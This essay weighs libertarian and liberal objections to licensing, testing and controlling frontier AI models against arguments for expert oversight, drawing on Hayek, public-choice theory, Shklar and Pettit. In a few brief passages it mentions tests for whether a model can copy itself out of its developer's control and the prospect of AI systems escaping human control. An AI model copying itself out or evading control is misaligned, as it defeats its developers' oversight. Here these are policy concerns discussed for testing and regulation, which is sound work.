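# Libertarian and liberal critiques of central control over AI development, compared with the case for expert oversight

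## What the dispute is about: who may decide which AI models are built and released

Governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere are working out how much say their officials should have over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some legislators want an expert body that can test a new model and forbid its release. This is usually called technocratic oversight, meaning supervision by a specialist agency to which the legislature has delegated the power to set standards and to test, approve or forbid models. Libertarians and many liberals object because they expect such an agency to know too little, to come to favour the largest firms, or to use its veto against rivals and critics of the government. Its defenders answer that some harms from AI would be too large or too sudden for markets and courts to deal with afterwards.

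An AI model is the trained core of a product such as ChatGPT. Its developer trains it by running large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips. This produces a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy and, with enough hardware, run. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to measure, so definitions often use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models.

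Few firms can afford to work at that level. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026, though the survey has so far covered only American companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also assumes roughly five developers, and suggests that with so few, a government could assess the models itself. By contrast, Koonin, a fellow of the Hoover Institution, describes frontier development in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, and says no single country can restrain it.

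The distance between the leaders and everyone else matters more than the two counts. In Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (October 2026), Lee and Barry put the best open-weight model, which anyone may download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that lag holds, a law binding only the five American firms would control access to a given level of hacking skill for about half a year, until an open-weight model reached the same level.

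### Six powers that go by the name of regulation

Koonin distinguishes control over the use of AI, for instance in hiring or medical diagnosis, from control over the development of more capable models. This dispute concerns development and release, where "regulation" can still mean any of six powers.

| Power | Who decides | When | By what criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The legislature says what a firm must publish; the firm decides the rest | Around release, and after an incident | Whether the firm published what the law lists, truthfully |
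| Liability | A court | After harm | Whether the firm caused the harm and, in most versions, failed to take reasonable care |
| Mandatory testing | A government or independent tester | Before release, sometimes before internal use | Results on set tests |
| Licensing | An agency | Before training or release, with a power to withdraw later | Whether the agency finds that the model meets its safety standards |
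| Limits on training | The legislature or an agency | Before and during training | A ceiling on computing power, on capability, or on how fast capability grows |
| State ownership | The government, as owner | At every stage | Whatever the government wants the model for |

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers of large frontier models to disclose how they govern risk and protects employees who report dangers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists written safety frameworks and incident reports among the duties. Developers do not need permission to release a model. However, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment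 Problem* that disclosure works only where an agency has the expertise to check what firms publish.

Liability does not require an AI agency. OpenAI already faces a class action over a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs argue the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence. Courts will have to decide who pays when one company makes a model and another builds a product on it. Lorica (2026) raises this difficulty in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* and adds that insurers have little historical data for pricing the risk.

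Testing a model produces information about it, while licensing makes its release depend on someone's approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that combine the two. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent testing organisations. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, but only MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced one. This matters when an agency is slow or short of staff, because a model that needs approval stays off the market until the agency acts, while one that the agency can only block can be released in the meantime.

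Limits on training apply before release, to what a firm may attempt in its own data centres. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to limit how fast capabilities grow. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Such limits must define what they forbid, and Lorica doubts that anyone has a usable definition for AI that improves itself. It is unclear, for example, whether a definition would cover an engineer who uses a coding assistant to tidy up the training software.

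State ownership would give the government the most control, since it would no longer need to instruct a private developer. California's SB 53 includes a related but much milder measure, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which is meant to serve start-ups and researchers and does not affect private firms' models.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Each of these powers can leave officials a little discretion or a lot, and much of the dispute is about how much. Discretion is the power to decide a case by judgement where the law does not settle the answer in advance. For example, a police officer who may turn back any driver he thinks unfit for the road has a lot of discretion. A legislature can pass a law of its own, called a statute, that forbids driving above 65 miles an hour. This is a rule, because drivers know in advance exactly what the law requires. A statute that requires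 people to drive safely is a standard, and its meaning becomes definite only when an officer or judge applies it to a particular driver. The legislature could also let the highway department set the speed limit for each road, which is delegated agency power. If the department posts a number, drivers again have a rule.

AI law already has examples of both rules and standards. The European Union's AI Act sets a rule by using a threshold of 10^25 training operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes. Numerical thresholds like this tend to become outdated. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the line, including several that were clearly no longer at the frontier. "Reasonable care" in a negligence suit is a standard.

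The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gives the director of the National Security Agency discretion to determine which models count as "covered", with the help of a classified testing process. Developers' participation is formally voluntary.

### The 2023 hearing and what followed

The idea of a federal licence for AI drew wide attention on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University; and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three concrete reforms. Altman first proposed a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence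 from a developer that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, for example on whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control. Marcus proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's and an agency that could recall products already in use.

Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the idea of a licence. He pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and he wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Montgomery disagreed, saying IBM preferred that existing agencies regulate particular uses according to their risk, although she conceded under questioning that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono could not see how a licensing scheme would work for such a vast technology. Altman replied that he had in mind the far more powerful systems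 to come, and that the models of 2023 did not need a licence.

Senator Jon Ossoff then asked where to set the threshold. Altman said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred one based on capabilities, such as whether a model could help create novel biological agents. A firm can check from its own records whether it has passed a computing threshold, but whether a model "could help" someone make a pathogen is a matter of judgement, so a capability threshold would give the agency more discretion.

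The main events since then run as follows.

- October 2023: President Biden orders federal agencies to develop AI standards.
- 2024: The European Union enacts its AI Act.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's order, as Koonin recounts.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump issues an order against state AI laws.
- June 2026: Trump's new order creates voluntary federal testing and disclaims any licensing requirement.
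- July 2026: The first FRONTIER Act goes to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).
- September 2026: Six companies sign White House safety commitments that have no enforcement mechanism.
- October 2026: AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier transparency laws: California, New York and Illinois.
- December 2026: Congress has the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals before it, while the companies agree to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

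### Who objects, and on what ground

Libertarians start from each person's right to control their own body and property. They hold that the state may punish force and fraud and enforce contracts, but that anything more needs a justification, which most regulation lacks. In technology policy, this leads to permissionless innovation, the principle that new technology is allowed by default and that anyone who wants to restrict it must show harm. On this view, training a model on one's own computers is a peaceful activity like any other.

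Classical liberals overlap with libertarians, and many people accept both labels. Classical liberals give government a larger role, including some provision for public safety, as long as it acts through general laws that people can know in advance and that also bind officials. A classical liberal can accept a clear duty to publish safety plans or pay for damage, and still reject an agency that decides case by case which models may be built and released.

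Liberals whose main concern is civil liberties are mostly comfortable with the state playing an active role in the economy. They fear arbitrary power, which its holder can use without following rules, giving reasons or facing review. They look to courts, rights of appeal and an elected legislature for protection. Many of them distrust large companies as much as officials, so an unregulated AI industry also worries them.

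These labels do not predict a person's view of AI very well. Writers who favour markets disagree about transparency, for example. In 2023 the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* opposed a licence, a new agency and mandatory audits, and warned of a "transparency trap". AEI, a think tank with similar sympathies, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Part of the difference is that R Street had in mind demands to explain how algorithms work, whereas the state laws require safety plans and incident reports. Koonin thinks requiring models to pass safety tests before release is unlikely to be effective, but wants transparency and accountability from whoever leads the field. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation but would give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal models.

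Supporters of regulation are also divided. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argued in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that a licence primarily excludes others, which enriches the firms that hold one. R Street also expected the leading AI companies to gain from a new regulator, and concluded that Congress should build on existing agencies rather than create one for AI. Wheeler, however, wanted a new agency with enforceable standards of behaviour for every AI provider, large or small.

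## The libertarian case: regulators lack the knowledge and the incentives to steer AI

Libertarians who oppose a new AI agency draw on two arguments that economists developed long before language models existed. The first is that officials at the centre of an industry cannot learn enough to direct it well. The second is that even officials who know enough face pressures to act against the public interest. Either argument could be true without the other, because lobbyists might win over a well-informed regulator, and a regulator who can't be corrupted might still know too little.

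### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning, in which one authority decides what a whole economy produces. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) held that the choice between such an authority and a market depends on which makes fuller use of what people know. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, a paper on how software firms handle ethics, breaks this reasoning into five conditions, roughly as follows.

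1. No single mind holds all the facts that a good decision needs, because those facts lie scattered among many people.
2. Many of them concern a particular time and place, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully put it into words.
3. Circumstances keep changing, so a central authority reacts too late even to what it manages to collect.
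4. Prices let people adjust to one another's circumstances without knowing what those circumstances are.
5. Prices can do this only where people own property and compete.

Hayek used tin to illustrate the role of prices. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for it, its price rises. Manufacturers use less of it, the makers of substitutes get more orders, and their suppliers notice in turn. Thousands of people economise on tin, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarcer. To get the same result, a planning board would have to ask every user how much tin they could do without, and many could not say until a higher price made them find out.

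In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek added that competition uncovers facts that nobody knew beforehand. A race would be pointless if everyone already knew who would win. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, finds two claims in Hayek's work: that markets use knowledge people already have, and that they create new knowledge through innovation. The claim about innovation matters more for AI, where neither firms nor officials know in advance which designs will work. It is also hard to test because, as Hayek admitted, nobody can check how well competition finds unknown facts without already knowing them. He relied instead on a broad comparison between societies that use competition and societies that do not.

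Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to technology law. A legislature that wants to regulate self-driving cars could, with effort, find out what cameras and radar can do. But it would also need to know how much risk people in each town will accept, what they would give up for convenience, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. Some of this information does not exist yet, because people settle what they prefer only when they have to choose. Dickinson makes a similar point about state laws against deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people. Such a law may stop some deceptive political advertisements but also discourage some good parody, and nobody knows how the gain compares with the loss. In his view, legislators could not solve the problem by using AI themselves.

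Adam Thierer, who made the case for permissionless innovation in a 2014 book of that name, applied the discovery argument to state ownership in June 2026. Senator Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and officials in the Trump administration had reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them. Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats both ideas as nationalisation, one "hard" and the other "soft". A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Hayek's argument applies almost unchanged to this case, because political decisions would replace the trial and error by which competing firms find out what works.

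### From planning an economy to testing a model

Testing a model for a specific danger requires much less knowledge than running the industry. An official would need to know what millions of people might do with AI models to decide how many a country should train, and for what purposes. Finding out whether one model can break into a well-defended computer network requires the model, a network and somebody competent to run the test. Even Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although he added that somebody must still choose them, and that scientific knowledge is only a small part of the knowledge an economy uses.

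Knowledge of what a model can do is closer to scientific knowledge than to local knowledge, such as the whereabouts of a half-empty ship, because the same model file behaves in much the same way wherever it runs. But a model's abilities also depend on the tools and instructions that users give it, and they change over time. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the pro-market Mercatus Center, notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers now update their models almost weekly, so an official's test results may soon describe a model that nobody uses.

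A second difficulty with extending Hayek's tin example to AI is that his remedy depends on prices. Manufacturers economise on tin because somebody charges them for it, but nobody charges a developer for the chance that its model will help a stranger make a pathogen, and the people who would die are not parties to any sale. Economists call such a cost an externality. A market can be very good at revealing what customers want and still give no signal about this kind of danger. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) class risks to national security and democratic stability as externalities, though they otherwise warn against overregulation.

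Gogoll describes a small version of the same gap inside software firms. An engineer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, and a manager may know why that matters to those users, but no price combines what they know. A regulator might do no better at collecting such knowledge, but Hayek's reason for preferring markets, that prices collect it, doesn't apply here. Libertarians reply that courts can supply the missing price by making firms pay for the harm they cause, which is why their proposals rely heavily on liability.

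The knowledge problem recurs when someone has to set the danger threshold. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. A test can show how many it finds, but whether the developer should release it depends on how quickly hospitals, banks and water companies can repair their systems, and how much their engineers would gain from using the model themselves. Hayek had this kind of scattered, local knowledge in mind.

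Officials must also know which dangers to test for, as Bronwyn Howell argues in AEI's *Regulating AI* by comparing AI with medicine. When a company develops a new drug, everyone knows who might be harmed (the people who take it), and earlier science gives some idea of what dose would be unsafe. Precaution with AI presumes similar knowledge of the harms.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has accepted much of this argument as it applied to the recent past. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls it "the Hayekian point" and says it weighed heavily in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic believed then that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might misbehave on its own, but it was much less sure what form the dangers would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. A law written then could easily have required a lot of pointless work and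 missed the worst risks.

Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, items that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were not on the list. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company policy. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for more precise rules later.

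Amodei now thinks the Hayekian point has weakened because the dangers are clearer. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models pose a real threat to cybersecurity. His reasoning resembles the libertarian position in making regulation depend on what regulators can know. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, an essay against licensing that followed Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, argued that any regulation aimed at an existential threat should wait until regulators understood the threat better, and Amodei is in effect saying that they have now waited long enough.

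Amodei's evidence does not cover everything he wants to regulate. He proposes mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated research that could speed up the other three. He presents only the cybersecurity threat as already demonstrated. Biological risks "may soon follow", he writes, and serious risks from autonomous AI may come soon after. By his own reasoning, the case for binding rules in June 2026 was strong for hacking and weaker for the rest. Libertarians will also note that his company would be among the few bound by such rules. For products that AI helps to invent, such as new medicines, Amodei still fears slow regulators more than lax ones.

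### The harm done by delay

The precautionary principle holds that government should act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it will occur. The innovator must show the new activity is safe. Permissionless innovation reverses that burden. In the 2014 book, which Dickinson cites, Thierer objected to public policy driven by "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios" because it leaves so little room for experiment.

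An essay in Law & Liberty makes the usual criticism of the precautionary principle, that its followers count the harms a technology might cause and overlook the harms it would have prevented. A rule that holds back a useful medical tool leaves some patients untreated, and a country that grows more slowly has less money to protect itself against climate change or the next pandemic. The essay calls the principle self-refuting because precaution creates its own risks, so anyone who applied it consistently would have to demand proof that a ban is safe before allowing it.

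That is a good argument against requiring proof of safety before anything may proceed, but a weaker one against milder forms of precaution. As Howell explains it in AEI's *Regulating AI*, the precautionary principle allows release with guardrails that keep any damage small.

In the discussion under Tabarrok's LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), two people estimated how many lives could be lost by delaying AI. Matthew Barnett pointed out that about 0.7% of people die in an ordinary year. If advanced AI would have saved them all, pausing its development for a year means that 0.7% of the people now alive die who would otherwise have lived. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, the pause is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

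Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the regulation under discussion, accepted this test. He guessed that a one-year pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so he thought hardly any measure could achieve that much. He found it plausible that a pause could meet the lower threshold of 0.7 points, but he doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer. The 0.7% figure is rough. It is too high if AI would take years to prevent most deaths, and too low in that it omits illness and lost income. Even so, the two men agreed on what a pause would have to achieve.

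Economists describe the same choice in terms of option value, the benefit of keeping a decision open until better information arrives. In comments to the White House's science policy office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) uses this idea to argue for restraint. Customers abandon a bad product, but no comparable process removes a bad regulation. A government that waits can see what goes wrong and write a narrower rule.

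Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, start from a similar uncertainty but recommend caution about the technology. In their model, society learns over time how much harm the misuse of a new technology can do, and it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Without regulation, firms adopt it at an inefficient pace when other people bear part of the damage.

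The value of waiting therefore depends on whether a premature law or a premature release would be harder to undo. ICLE has the better case for most everyday uses, where an employer who finds a fault in a hiring program can switch it off. Its case is weaker for a dangerous open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Winter and Bullock recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while the government builds the skill to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Many libertarians could accept avoiding overregulation but would worry about what a skilled and well-funded agency would do next.

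### Capture, bootleggers and blame

Libertarians would still worry even if officials knew everything they needed to know. Economists in the field of public choice assume that officials and politicians respond to rewards and penalties like everyone else, and ask what kind of regulation will result.

If a rule costs 250 million people two dollars each and brings five companies 100 million dollars apiece, each company will pay lawyers and lobbyists to defend it, while hardly any citizen will spend an afternoon fighting over two dollars. The regulator also depends on the companies for technical information, and its staff deal with them far more than with the public. George Stigler built the theory of regulatory capture on this imbalance in 1971. He concluded, in a passage Dickinson quotes, that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its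 benefit".

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Ball observes that it often grows out of ordinary dealings between regulators and firms, because a regulator who understands less than the firm finds it hard not to defer. Dickinson adds that large firms tend to propose their existing internal practices as the standard for everyone. If regulators adopt these practices, smaller competitors that build their systems differently must change them, while the large firms can continue as before.

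Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and their moral arguments gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also gained because the laws shut their legal competitors for one day a week. Critics of AI licensing cast people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and the leading laboratories as the bootleggers. Law & Liberty does not use Yandle's terms, but it similarly predicts that under Altman's proposal, OpenAI and other established companies would deal with a licensing agency more easily than start-ups could. Yandle's account helps predict who will lobby for a rule, but not whether the rule does any good, since Sunday drinking may be harmful whoever profits from the ban.

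Officials also have a personal reason to refuse licenses, even when approval would be better for the country. Law & Liberty describes an official who must decide whether to license a new AI company. If the official approves the company and its product causes trouble, the public will blame the official. If the official rejects a company that would have produced something valuable and harmless, few people will protest, because they will never see the product.

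This account fits start-ups better than frontier developers. If an agency blocked the next model from OpenAI or Google, the company, its investors and its customers would complain, and journalists would report it. The two predictions are also in some tension, since a captured agency should be lenient and a frightened one strict. Both could be true if the agency is lenient towards the large firms it knows and strict towards everyone else. Libertarians would consider that the worst outcome, and it would also be bad for safety, since the largest firms train the most capable models.

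### What the critics expect from an AI agency

Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, grants that AI companies create large risks for other people and that competition may make them move too fast. He does not think this justifies government control, because he thinks governments have worse incentives. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so he expects politicians to neglect the risk, as he says they have neglected public debt and climate change. He argues that they have much stronger reasons to want AI for weapons, policing and propaganda. Regulation would then hold back civilian uses while governments raced ahead with the most dangerous ones, as he thinks happened with nuclear technology.

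Tabarrok also warns campaigners that they may get a law passed and then be unable to control how it is used. Environmentalists of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects. According to Tabarrok, its exemptions now cover oil and gas but not solar or wind farms, so it obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. He notes that at the 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. In reply to critics, Tabarrok argued that even a campaign for one carefully chosen measure makes people more afraid of AI, and that others can use this fear to promote much worse measures.

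A reader called cousin_it asked why anyone should instead trust companies that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the future, because it affects the value of what they own. A retiring farmer who exhausts his soil gets less for the farm, whereas a politician at the end of his term has nothing to sell. Cousin_it objected that this reasoning implies no elected official would ever serve the public. The farm analogy also applies poorly to catastrophes. The farmer looks after the soil because he owns it, but damage to his neighbours lowers the price of the farm only if a court makes him pay for it, and he cannot lose more than he has.

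Kokotajlo objected that supporters of regulation already knew all this. They accepted that regulation often fails, but believed that a world without it was even more likely to end in disaster. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was not convinced that they had thought it through. He had seen very little writing on how regulatory capture might make a catastrophe more likely, and he distrusted the reasoning that a bad option is worth trying because the alternative is worse. He quoted Scott Garrabrant's advice that people who think everything is doomed "should try not to mess anything up". If they are right, they will probably lose whatever they do. Their best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case drastic action could do great damage.

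Ngo then argued that the long-standing alliance between people who put the chance of catastrophe at about 10% and people who put it above 80% no longer made sense. In his judgement, regulation strict enough to reassure the pessimists had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI do what its designers intend. Another commenter replied that nearly all the policy specialists they knew had considered these dangers. Ngo agreed that the specialists could name the dangers, but said he had meant the kind of thinking that leads to a paper or at least a blog post.

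Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery that often goes badly but that doctors attempt because the patient will probably die without it. He also distinguished the measures he wanted from regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. At most, he wanted all research towards human-level general AI confined to a single United Nations project. Ngo's warning applies fully to the United Nations project, because it would concentrate control over AI in one institution, but hardly at all to the disclosure requirement.

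The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn had described the likely failures in more detail a year earlier, in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023). The post consists of four short stories, and the first two involve an imaginary AI and ML Safety Administration.

- An engineer on a safety team suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has found. Her manager orders her to work on a minor fault in face recognition, because that is what the agency's outdated rules cover.
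- A small group cannot get permission to use enough chips for a harmless study of how models work inside. Defence contractors and large laboratories get theirs easily, since officials know them and designed the forms around their requests.
- Frightened by a film, the United States bans most AI work. Researchers move abroad, and within a few years the technology has caught up in countries that care less about safety.
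- A law forbids large models without a licence, which ends useful open-source work. Everyone has to buy from three large companies, whose profits double.

1a3orn presents these as patterns and does not expect all of them to occur. The engineer's story is the easiest to believe, because Amodei later reported much the same thing at Anthropic, which had written the outdated rules itself. One reader objected that the regulation of aircraft manufacture probably has several of these faults too, and that flying is still safer with regulation than without it. 1a3orn replied that people broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe but disagree wildly about AI. A law passed in those conditions would fix in place the opinions of whoever won the political fight. This is a fair answer for 2023, but it weakens as testers come to agree on how to measure particular dangers, and Amodei now takes aviation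 as his model.

Ball worries less than most about AI companies capturing their regulator because, he writes, technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. Dickinson disagrees, citing industry's part in shaping California's 2018 privacy law. Ball expects more trouble from people whose income AI threatens, among them teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies. These are some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics, and a single agency with authority over all frontier AI would give them one place to lobby for obstacles to its use. Lawyers, for example, might ask for a rule that a licensed lawyer must check any legal advice from an AI system. Ball accepts that these groups have every right to lobby, but he wants elected legislators to settle such conflicts in the open and fears that a technical agency would make it easy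 for them to avoid doing so.

Ball adds some practical objections. Anyone who supervises AI will need to use it, and government departments are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may also underfund an agency that it supports in principle. Both parties have backed the export controls on AI chips since 2022, yet the bureau that enforces them lacks money and runs on old computer systems. Companies would hesitate to share commercial secrets with a body that could use the information against them. Law & Liberty and Dickinson also doubt that government can attract enough experts, but Ball points out that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff despite the obstacles.

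Most of these objections apply to any agency, as Ball acknowledges. He questions the assumption that regulation must come from a single supplier when people distrust monopolies almost everywhere else. He proposes that private bodies, supervised by the government, compete to certify developers.

### What libertarians want instead

These arguments still leave room for law. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek wanted the state to set rules for general types of situation and to leave whatever depends on time and place to the people involved. He argued that people can plan only if they can predict what the state will do, so it must fix the rules in advance. For AI, libertarians usually start with existing laws. ICLE notes that federal agencies enforce laws against deception, discrimination and unsafe products whether or not the offender used an algorithm. In an essay for the R Street Institute, Thierer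 likewise prefers generally applicable regulations, or broad taxes, to government ownership.

Dickinson puts most of his trust in the common law, the body of principles that judges develop case by case. Someone who suffers harm sues, and a court applies old ideas such as negligence or fraud to the new facts. This requires much less foresight than a statute, because the judge needs to know only what happened in one case, after it has happened. However, somebody must be hurt first. The law has always worked this way for most harms, but that is far less acceptable where the harm could be enormous, and the Law & Liberty essay concedes that no existing law deals with an AI system that escapes human control. The essay argues that such an event is unlikely because there is no reason to think an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone, or that a superintelligent one would be ignorant enough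 to destroy humanity by mistake.

Where new rules are necessary, ICLE wants agencies to review them regularly and the rules to expire unless legislators renew them. It also asks Congress to override state laws on how developers design and train models, but to let states enforce their general consumer protection laws. Its favourite precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to warn passengers of the dangers in writing and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this restraint with the growth of an industry that now has reusable rockets and private lunar landers.

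The precedent supports a narrower conclusion than ICLE draws from it. The passengers had agreed to take the risk, and the agency kept its power throughout to license launches and enforce safety standards to protect everyone else. Victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or pathogen would be like the people on the ground, whose protections Congress did not suspend.

Many libertarians would also accept narrow rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on its development. Ball agrees that prosecuting fraud and other crimes should remain the main way of dealing with illegal conduct, but he sees two weaknesses in regulating only use. Laws about use often become paperwork that businesses must complete before they have harmed anyone, which raises costs for every firm that adopts AI. They can also put the burden on the wrong people. He imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful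 frauds in a day. Under a law that covers only use, the police must pursue each fraud separately at the taxpayer's expense, while the developer has little or no duty to make the next 10,000 harder. Ball concludes that developers must bear a meaningful share of such costs, although he does not think lawsuits are the best way to achieve this.

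## The liberal case: control over AI is a power that can be turned against citizens

A government could, in principle, answer the objections about knowledge and capture by hiring excellent scientists and keeping lobbyists away from them. Liberals have another objection that these steps would not answer. If people come to rely on AI for their work, their news and their dealings with the state, whoever controls access to the best models has power over them. Even an expert and honest agency would have that power, and its next director, or the next president, could misuse it.

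### Fear, domination and the rule of law

Judith Shklar's 1989 essay *The Liberalism of Fear* starts from the worst things that states do. Most political theories instead start from something good, such as happiness or equality, and ask how a state could bring it about. Shklar, a Harvard political theorist whose family had fled Latvia in 1939, held that liberals should above all prevent cruelty by officials and the fear of it, because frightened people cannot make free decisions about their own lives. She concluded from history that some officials will act brutally or outside the law unless somebody stops them.

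Judith Shklar writes, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Judith Shklar* (2006), that "no amount of benevolence can ever suffice" to protect an unarmed population from the people who govern it. A liberal state therefore builds suspicion into its institutions. This does not make Shklar a libertarian. Walzer, in *On Negative Politics*, describes the state in her thought as a shelter that protects people even from its own agents, and Hall, in *Complacent and Conservative?*, argues that critics have misread her. A follower of Shklar can want the government to stop an AI-assisted attack on a hospital and still ask who could stop the government from abusing its power.

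Shklar's main safeguard was the rule of law, which she understood as a limit on rulers. In a 1987 essay, she preferred the version she found in Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French theorist. It aims only to protect people from aggression by their rulers, and it relies on a few institutions, chiefly fair procedure and independent judges. Hayek's requirement that rules be general goes further. An AI agency would fall short of Montesquieu's standard if its director could withdraw a model on evidence that neither the developer nor a judge ever saw.

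The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a power to interfere with people at will wrongs them even if its holder never uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, this slave would be free, which Pettit thinks is plainly wrong. The slave still depends on the master's goodwill, and so has reason to watch his moods, flatter him and avoid giving offence. Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, and freedom as non-domination, the absence of that capacity. A law may therefore interfere with citizens a good deal without dominating them, provided they can contest it and it has to follow their common interests.

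Pettit's theory helps explain a complaint from the AI industry's defenders in 2026, after the US government used export controls against an Anthropic model. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports that Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote that the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". They expected companies to delay new models as a result. Companies that no official had acted against would also delay, and so would behave much like Pettit's slave.

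Some liberal philosophers deny that an unused power takes away anybody's freedom. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a kind master restricts his slave's freedom only to the extent that he is likely to interfere. Thomas Simpson (2017) objects that a large enough group of citizens could always combine against any individual, which would make non-domination impossible to achieve. The mere possibility that a future president will misuse an AI licensing agency is therefore a weak argument against it, since he could also misuse the army. Liberals need to give a reason to expect misuse, or evidence that the power changes people's behaviour even while it is unused. Thierer and Chilson predict such a change in behaviour.

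### Full access for a few

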